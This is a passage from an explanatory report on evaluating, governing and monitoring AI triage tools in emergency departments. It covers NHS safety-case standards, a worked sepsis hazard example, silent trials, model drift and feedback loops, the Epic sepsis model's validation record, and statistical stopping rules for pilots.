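2. Test the tool on the hospital's own past patients, with a calibration plot and results for key groups.
3. Run it silently on live patients, so that staff can compare its output with the nurses' decisions before it affects anyone.
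4. Test nurses with deliberately wrong recommendations.
5. Launch it in one department, with limits that the hospital has set in advance for stopping.

Someone who has the power to refuse and didn't negotiate the purchase should sign each step. The steps would also catch a common kind of drift, in which staff start using a bed forecast to choose between patients just because it's on the screen.

### The rules in England

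Three sets of rules apply in an English hospital, and the first is device law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates devices in Britain under 2002 regulations based on older EU law. These rules have put much decision-support software in the lowest class, where the maker declares its own compliance. The agency has said it intends to move such software into higher classes. A hospital should ask which class a product is in and who checked it, because a product described as "registered with the regulator" may not have been checked by anyone outside the company.

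The second set consists of two clinical safety standards, which are mandatory for the NHS in England under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. DCB0129 applies to the maker of a health IT system, and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses it. Both require:

- a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with training in risk management
- a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how likely and serious it is, and what controls it
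- a safety case report, which argues from that evidence that the system is safe enough to use

These standards don't depend on whether the software is a medical device, so a tool that chooses beds can need a safety case even if device law doesn't cover it. The hospital also has to do more than file the maker's report, because the maker doesn't know local conditions, such as whether the department has only one triage nurse at night or whether its blood pressure machine often goes missing. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, so a hospital should check which version is in force before it starts.

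The third set, NICE's *Evidence standards framework*, is advisory. It sorts digital products by what they do and recommends more evidence for those that influence diagnosis or treatment. It also recommends that the company define how much professional oversight its product needs. NICE can go further and attach conditions to the use of a particular product, as it did with DERM.

These rules may soon need to cover more than advice to staff. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation in the NHS*, Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026) report that humans still review the final decisions when AI triages patients at their first contact with the NHS, but that policymakers and developers are discussing full automation. Their evaluation of AI triage, mostly in general practice, should finish at the end of January 2027. One of its aims is to develop a practical method for evaluating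 and monitoring such tools.

### What the technical standards add

Laws on devices say what a maker must achieve, and technical standards describe accepted ways to do it. Four of them are likely to turn up in a vendor's documents:

- ISO 14971 sets out how a device maker should find hazards, estimate their risks, control them and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
- IEC 62304 covers how to develop and maintain medical software, with stricter steps for software that could cause serious injury or death.
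- BS 30440 is a British specification for validating AI in healthcare, from development to monitoring, against which an auditor can check a product.
- AMLAS, a method from the University of York, shows how to build a safety argument for a machine-learning component, starting with safety requirements and going through the data, the model, its testing and its installation.

A certificate for IEC 62304 shows that the company develops software carefully. A carefully developed program can still run a badly calibrated model.

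| Rule or standard | Binding? | Nearest it comes to calibration or a review threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for triage from December 2027 | Declared accuracy, and tests against thresholds set in advance |
| EU and UK device law | Yes | Evidence that the device performs as intended |
| FDA decision-support guidance | No, but the underlying law is | Description of validation results and missing inputs |
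| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | No | Assessment of risk and bias |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Yes, for the NHS in England | Evidence that each hazard is under control |
| NICE evidence framework | No | Evidence of performance, and a defined level of oversight |
| ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 | Not in themselves, but regulators usually expect them | Criteria for acceptable risk (ISO 14971) |
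| BS 30440 | No | Evidence from validation |
| AMLAS | No | Safety requirements that can include either |

Nothing in the table sets a required level of calibration or a review threshold for triage. This is partly reasonable, since the right threshold depends on a hospital's patients and staff, but it means a tool could comply with everything listed and still use a threshold that nobody can justify. The safety case is the best place to require that justification, because it has to link each number to a possible harm.

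### A safety case for one hazard

A safety case consists of a claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, an argument that breaks that claim into smaller ones, and evidence for each smaller claim. This example uses invented numbers and follows a single hazard, though a real case for an urgency tool might cover dozens.

The hospital wants to use the tool for adults who walk into its emergency department, with a nurse confirming every triage level. Its safety case claims, among other things, that the tool will not increase the number of patients with sepsis who end up at level 4.

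For example, a 74-year-old man with a urinary infection could have a normal pulse of 88 because he takes tablets that slow his heart. He has no fever, and he tells the nurse that his back hurts. The tool recommends level 4 with 93% confidence, and he sits in the waiting room for three hours while his blood pressure falls.

The department sees about 110,000 patients a year, and 1,100 of them have sepsis. Before the tool, nurses put 33 of these at level 4. When the hospital ran the tool on the same year's records, the tool put 44 there. The hazard log lists the main causes, with a control for each and the evidence that the control works.

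| Cause | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A vital sign is missing or mistyped | The tool gives no level until the nurse enters or confirms it | Tests with deleted and altered readings |
| The patient lacks the usual signs of sepsis | A rule gives at least level 3 to anyone with a possible infection and new weakness or confusion | The rule would have caught 22 of the tool's 44 errors |
| The model puts the risk too low for some groups | Recalibration on local patients | Calibration plots by age, sex, ethnicity and insulin use |
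| The nurse accepts a wrong recommendation | The nurse sees the inputs and confirms the level | Nurses corrected 12 of 40 seeded errors |
| The patient gets worse while waiting | Staff repeat the vital signs every hour | An audit found 60% of the repeats done on time |

The rule would catch the man if he mentioned that he had also been too weak to climb the stairs. If he mentioned only his back, the rule would miss him and the nurse would be the next safeguard.

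The rule leaves 22 errors a year. In the hospital's test, nurses corrected 30% of the tool's wrong level 4 recommendations, which would leave about 15. With only 40 seeded test cases, the true share could plausibly be from 17% to 47%, so between 12 and 18 errors could remain. The seeded cases all had to be ones that the rule misses, because nurses would probably do better on infected patients who are newly confused, and the rule already handles those.

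Fifteen is less than half of the 33 patients whom nurses misplaced before, but the comparison is unfair because the hospital could introduce the infection rule without buying the tool. If the rule also caught half of the nurses' errors, 16 or 17 would remain. The tool would then make no clear difference to septic patients, and the hospital would need another reason to buy it, such as shorter waits or fewer missed heart attacks.

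The count also leaves out patients whom the tool placed correctly but the nurse then moved down to level 4. The hospital would need to count them too.

#### Rating the risk

NHS guidance on the two safety standards includes a matrix that combines severity and likelihood into a rating from 1 to 5. One patient's death counts as "major", the second most serious of five categories. Likelihood also has five categories, labelled with words such as "low" and "very low". The hospital might define "low" as less than once a year and "very low" as less than once in ten years.

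If 2% of the misplaced patients died because of the delay, 15 misplaced patients a year would mean about one death every three years. The likelihood is "low" and the risk rating is 3. The hospital may accept a risk at that level only if reducing it further is impractical. Further reduction is practical here, because 40% of the hourly checks are late and the hospital could fix that before launch. Alternatively, it could keep the tool from recommending level 4 for anyone over 65 until the late checks are fixed.

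The 2% is the weakest number in the case because Sax and colleagues didn't measure the harm that triage delays caused. The safety case should state that the figure is an assumption and show the result for other values. At 10%, there would be three deaths every two years, and the rating would go up.

### Why "a nurse reviews it" is not evidence

A hazard log entry such as "a nurse reviews every recommendation" describes a control but does not show how well it works. The entry would be true whether nurses catch nearly every error or accept every recommendation without checking it.

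The difference can decide whether the hospital goes ahead. If the hospital had skipped the seeded test and assumed that nurses would catch 90% of the remaining errors, it would have expected two misplaced patients a year instead of 15, and one death about every 23 years. The likelihood would have dropped to "very low" and the rating to 2, at which the hospital could accept the risk if further controls cost more than they were worth. It might then have launched the tool without fixing the late checks.

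Training records, signed policies and a log full of confirmations show only that the nurses attended a course and clicked to confirm. The Conversation's *AI in the Emergency Department* (2026) argues that doctors' power to override an AI "is not, by itself, a safety system". Someone must also decide which tools to use, who may change them and how to spot harm.

The seeded test isn't perfect evidence either, because nurses who know they are being tested may be more careful than they would be at 3 a.m. with 40 people waiting. The hospital could repeat the test with the time limits and interruptions of a busy shift and use the worse result in the safety case.

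### Whether safety cases make anything safer

The best-known criticism of safety cases followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that it was full of errors and that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

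Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that the method itself encourages this, because a team that has to show a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook other evidence. She would have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. A team working on AI triage can easily make the same mistake, because the hospital has often paid for the software and announced it by the time someone writes the safety case.

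Defenders, including the York researchers who developed AMLAS, reply that a safety case at least opens the reasoning to criticism. A checklist can confirm that a hospital tested its model and trained its nurses, but it won't show that the test left out the patients who matter most, or that the estimate of remaining risk depends on an untested figure of 90%. Defenders also accept that a safety case does little good unless someone competent reads it critically.

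Both sides are partly right, and there is little direct evidence on whether safety cases reduce harm to patients. Before the clinical safety officer signs, a hospital can answer much of Leveson's objection by paying someone outside the project to argue that the tool is unsafe. In the sepsis example, a good critic would soon have asked what the infection rule could do without the AI.

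## Monitoring the system after it goes live

A safety case depends on estimates made before launch, such as the share of wrong recommendations that nurses will correct. Once the tool is in use, the hospital can replace those estimates with counts. This is hard because serious harm is rare and the tool changes the outcomes the hospital would use to judge it.

Published studies offer little guidance on monitoring these systems after they go live. Saleem and colleagues found that only two of the 20 studies they reviewed evaluated a tool after deployment. *From Triage to Discharge* (2026) reviewed 46 papers on language-processing AI in emergency departments. One of those papers collected its data alongside live care, and none reported a tool in clinical use in an emergency department.

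### The silent run

In a silent run, the model scores live patients, but nobody treating them sees the output. The patients face almost no risk, and the model has to work with the hospital's real data feeds at the time clinicians are making decisions.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes an extreme case at a children's hospital in Toronto. A model read ultrasound images of swollen kidneys and predicted which infants would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on past images but 0.50, no better than chance, in the silent run, where it flagged every kidney. The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before, but giving the model their ages barely helped. Most of the problem was the file format. The old images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and converting the new ones to JPEG raised the AUC to about 0.85. A triage tool could fail in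 the same way if it was built for temperatures in Celsius and a new form recorded them in Fahrenheit.

Silent runs also find errors in the original test. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes software for running models inside a records system, gives the example of a test that excluded patients based on information that isn't available at the time of prediction. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes using the results of a silent run in England to prepare a DCB0160 safety case.

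A silent run can't show how staff will respond to the tool, and it may miss practical problems. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a tool in Kenyan clinics whose advice often arrived late because the clinics' systems were slow. The team discovered this only by watching clinicians at work after launch. A hospital should therefore time the tool's responses on its own computers during a busy evening.

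Hospitals should also check the system's output against what happened to the patients. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials. Most reported measures like the AUC, and far fewer checked the outputs against the clinical facts. There are no formal guidelines yet, though Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that an international project is developing some.

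The hospital should keep the silent run's data permanently. After launch, it will be hard to get outcomes that the tool hasn't influenced.

### What to track

| Measure | How often | What a change might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted and observed critical illness, by risk band | Monthly | The probabilities need recalibrating |
| The same for key groups, such as insulin users | Quarterly or yearly | The tool has become less safe for one group |
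| Critically ill patients left at levels 3 to 5 | Monthly | Undertriage by the tool, the nurses or both |
| Share of cases deferred | Weekly | Missing data or unfamiliar patients |
| Overrides, upwards and downwards | Weekly | Staff distrust the tool, or have stopped checking it |
| Response times and outages | Continuously | Nurses are working without the tool |
| Versions of the model and the forms | At every change | Earlier test results may no longer apply |

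If nurses used to change 8% of the tool's recommendations and now change 1%, the tool may have improved or the nurses may have stopped checking. Adding a few test cases with deliberately wrong recommendations would help the hospital tell which.

Hospitals need to monitor small patient groups over longer periods. If 1,000 insulin users visit in a month and 1.5% of such patients typically need critical care, the hospital expects 15 cases, but chance alone could produce anything from 8 to 23, so a monthly chart for this group would mostly show random variation.

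Outcomes also take time to appear. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests monitoring an earlier outcome as a warning, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. For triage, the hospital could count transfers to intensive care within 24 hours. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) recommends setting the triggers for recalibration or suspension in advance and naming the people responsible. Otherwise, the staff who chose the tool may have to decide after a month of poor results whether those results require action.

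### Why performance changes

The patients may change, for example when a nearby clinic closes. The record forms may also change, or the habits of the staff who fill them in. The vendor may update the model, and a hospital that reaches an LLM through the vendor's servers might not notice. The hospital's contract should require notice of any new version, followed by another silent run.

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, measured how a model performs as it ages. The model predicted at triage whether a hospital near Perth, Australia, would admit each patient. They trained it on visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 visits from the next six years.

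The average AUC in the later years was 0.875, slightly higher than the 0.860 in training, so a hospital that tracked only the AUC would have seen nothing wrong. But the expected calibration error rose from 0.012 to 0.047, and the bed forecast was off by an average of 7.4 beds a day, at a hospital that admitted about 62 patients a day. The worst quarter was in early 2022, during the region's first major wave of COVID-19.

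Retraining every six months reduced the error in the bed forecasts to about four beds a day, and retraining every three months was no better. The retrained models' forecasts still got worse over the years, perhaps because each retraining used all the old data, so recent changes had little effect. Retraining was easier here than it would be in live use, because staff never saw the predictions.

### When a useful tool looks wrong

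Suppose that in 10,000 visits, 150 patients would need critical care if nobody treated them early. The tool flags 1,000 patients, including 125 of the 150. Doctors see the flagged patients sooner and prevent 50 of them from deteriorating.

| | No early treatment | With early treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who need critical care | 125 of 1,000 | 75 of 1,000 |
| Unflagged patients who need critical care | 25 of 9,000 | 25 of 9,000 |
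| Share of critical patients the tool flagged | 83% | 75% |

The tool has saved 50 people from critical illness, which has lowered its measured detection rate by eight percentage points. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When the tool increased the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, its measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of the true value, even though the model hadn't changed.

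Retraining on these records can harm patients, as *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) explains. Suppose 1,000 patients like the breathless woman each have a 10% risk of needing critical care, and the department puts anyone at 8% or above at level 2. Early treatment halves the number who deteriorate, from 100 to 50. A model retrained on those records estimates their risk at 5% and recommends level 3. The next 1,000 such patients therefore wait longer, and 100 of them deteriorate. Another retraining would raise the estimate back to 10%, so the recommendation for these patients could keep alternating between level 2 and level 3.

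The opposite can happen when a low score leads staff to withhold treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers a machine to oxygenate the blood only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model estimates a 9% chance for a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get the machine and dies. After retraining, the model estimates that the next such patient has no chance of survival. This loop is harder to spot because the predictions keep coming true. It is a particular danger for software that helps to allocate intensive care beds.

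### What the remedies cost

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that updating a model safely requires recent data on patients treated without it. The cleanest way to get this data is to hide the tool's output for a random group of patients. Recording the nurse's judgement first isn't enough if the nurse then sees the tool's recommendation, which can still affect the patient's care.

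Patients in a hold-out group lose whatever benefit the tool brings. In a department with 110,000 visits a year, a 5% hold-out group would contain 5,500 visits and about 83 patients who need critical care. If the tool raises the share of these patients placed at level 1 or 2 from 79% to 83%, as it may have done at Yale, the hold-out would leave three or four more critically ill patients a year too far back in the queue. It would also let the hospital estimate the model's true detection rate to within about eight percentage points. This is hard to justify if the tool works and staff already trust it, but much more worthwhile if nobody is sure that it works.

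Ansari and colleagues propose estimating what would have happened without the tool. In their simulations, the corrected figures closely matched the true ones. But the method requires a good estimate of how much the treatment helps, which depends on knowing every important reason some patients got it and others didn't. Nobody can fully check from hospital records whether all those reasons are known. The method also works only for yes-or-no outcomes with a single prediction per patient.

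Ansari and colleagues warn that adding treatment to the model as another input can make things worse. Sicker patients get more treatment, so the model may learn that treatment is a sign of danger. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend randomising whole units or hospitals, though they concede that such trials can take years and that the model may be out of date by the time they finish.

The rate of critical care among unflagged patients is useful and needs no correction. In the table, it is 25 of 9,000 in both columns. Ansari and colleagues show that this rate stays valid as long as the tool affects care only through its alerts. A low-urgency triage level may also make staff less attentive, which would raise the rate, but the hospital would want to detect that harm.

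### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems' sepsis model is the best-known warning about relying on a vendor's figures. Epic, which supplies records software to more than half of US hospitals, released the model in 2018. It scored patients every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It raised alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

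Much of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis and its onset. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. This is leakage again, because those clinicians already suspected sepsis. The outside test excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

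Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and adjusts it to each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version in 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems. The new version did better than the first at all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92.

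False alarms are still a problem. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The required threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. In the first hour, when triage happens, the model also gives no reliable score without a blood count, which excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases.

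The 2026 test had its own feedback problem because staff could see the alerts. A patient counted as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert might prompt those orders, making its prediction look correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, so the effect was probably small. They didn't measure whether using the model reduced deaths.

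By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study.

### What a quiet pilot can't rule out

Suppose a hospital uses a triage tool for 3,000 patients and finds no death caused by a wrong level. The highest true death rate *p* that is still plausible is the one that would give no deaths 5% of the time:

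$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

If no events occur in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The stricter two-sided interval raises this limit to about 3.7/*n*. A rate of 0.1% would mean 110 deaths a year in the department with 110,000 annual visits.

Undertriage is more common than death, but it is still hard to measure. If 1.5% of patients need critical care, 10,000 visits include 150 of them. If the tool and the nurses place 83% of these at level 1 or 2, the margin of error is

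$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.83 \times 0.17}{150}} \approx 0.06$$

The true rate could therefore be from 77% to 89%. The whole improvement at Yale would fit inside that range. A hospital would need about 87,000 visits before the launch and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a change as large as Yale's.

A pilot with 2,000 visits would include about 30 critically ill patients, so the share of them who are mis-triaged could be estimated only with a margin of error of 13 percentage points. That is enough to detect a severe failure, such as a tool that leads nurses to mis-triage half of the 30. The pilot can measure common events more precisely. If the tool defers 30% of cases, 2,000 visits are enough to estimate that share to within two points. The hospital will also learn how often the software fails and whether nurses have time to read its advice. A successful small pilot is a reason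 to run a larger one, but it provides very little evidence about rare harm.

### An example stopping rule

Suppose the hospital accepted the tool on the understanding that about 25 critically ill patients in every 10,000 visits would end up at levels 3 to 5. For a department with 110,000 visits a year, that is about a month's work. It could adopt these rules:

- At 35 or more such patients in 10,000 visits, a clinician from outside the project reviews every case within a week.
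- At 40 or more, the hospital switches the tool off until it has found the cause.
- If the tool shows a recommendation for the wrong patient, or the vendor changes the model without notice, the hospital switches it off the same day.
- The senior nurse on duty can switch it off at any time without asking permission.

If nothing has changed, chance alone will trigger a review about once every two or three years and a shutdown about once every 25 years. If the number of misplaced patients doubles, the rule will almost certainly shut the tool down after the first 10,000 visits. A 50% rise, to between 37 and 38 patients a month, is harder to catch. It would trigger a review after the first month about two times in three and a shutdown about one time in three, and meanwhile 12 or 13 more patients a month would wait too long.

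With a review limit of 30, the hospital would detect that rise sooner, but chance alone would trigger about two reviews a year, and staff might stop taking them seriously. The hospital should also track how many critically ill patients arrive, since a bad flu season could trigger a review even if the tool works as well as before.

### Confirmed harm and missing reports

Incident reports can reveal harm that nobody thought to count, but only if someone suspects the software contributed. When a patient collapses in the waiting room, staff may record a "delayed diagnosis" and leave out what the tool recommended.

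An AI referral tool could fail without staff noticing, as ordinary software did in one confirmed case. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs reported in 2022 that a new records system at a hospital in Spokane had sent more than 11,000 orders, including referrals to specialists, to a queue that staff didn't know existed. Reviewers linked the failure to 149 cases of patient harm.

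A low number of harm reports would be weak evidence that AI triage is safe. A hospital can improve its reports by automatically recording the model's version, its recommendation and the nurse's decision on the incident form.

Research studies have the same gap. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, looked for prospective studies of real patients outside hospitals. They found four, all of tools that used fixed rules or decision trees rather than machine learning or LLMs. The four studies reported no serious adverse events, but they had not assessed adverse events.

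The four studies measured agreement with a nurse or doctor, or later visits to an emergency department. In the Finnish study, 17.2% of the tool's recommendations were less urgent than the nurse's, but the definition of "safe" allowed many of these, so 97.6% of recommendations counted as safe. Together, the studies recruited 7,043 people, but only 1,303 contributed to the combined estimate of safe triage. The estimate was 90.8%, with a confidence interval from 31.9% to 99.5%, which leaves the true rate very uncertain. None of the studies compared safety between groups of patients, although three had recorded age and sex.

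Even if researchers had followed all 1,303 people and found no serious harm, the true rate could still have been as high as 0.23%, by the rule of three. Patients in England sent general practices 8.3 million online requests in October 2025. If AI triage handled them all, harm at that rate would affect about 19,000 people a month. The health service announced a national rollout of AI triage through its app in 2026, before anyone had published a prospective safety evaluation.
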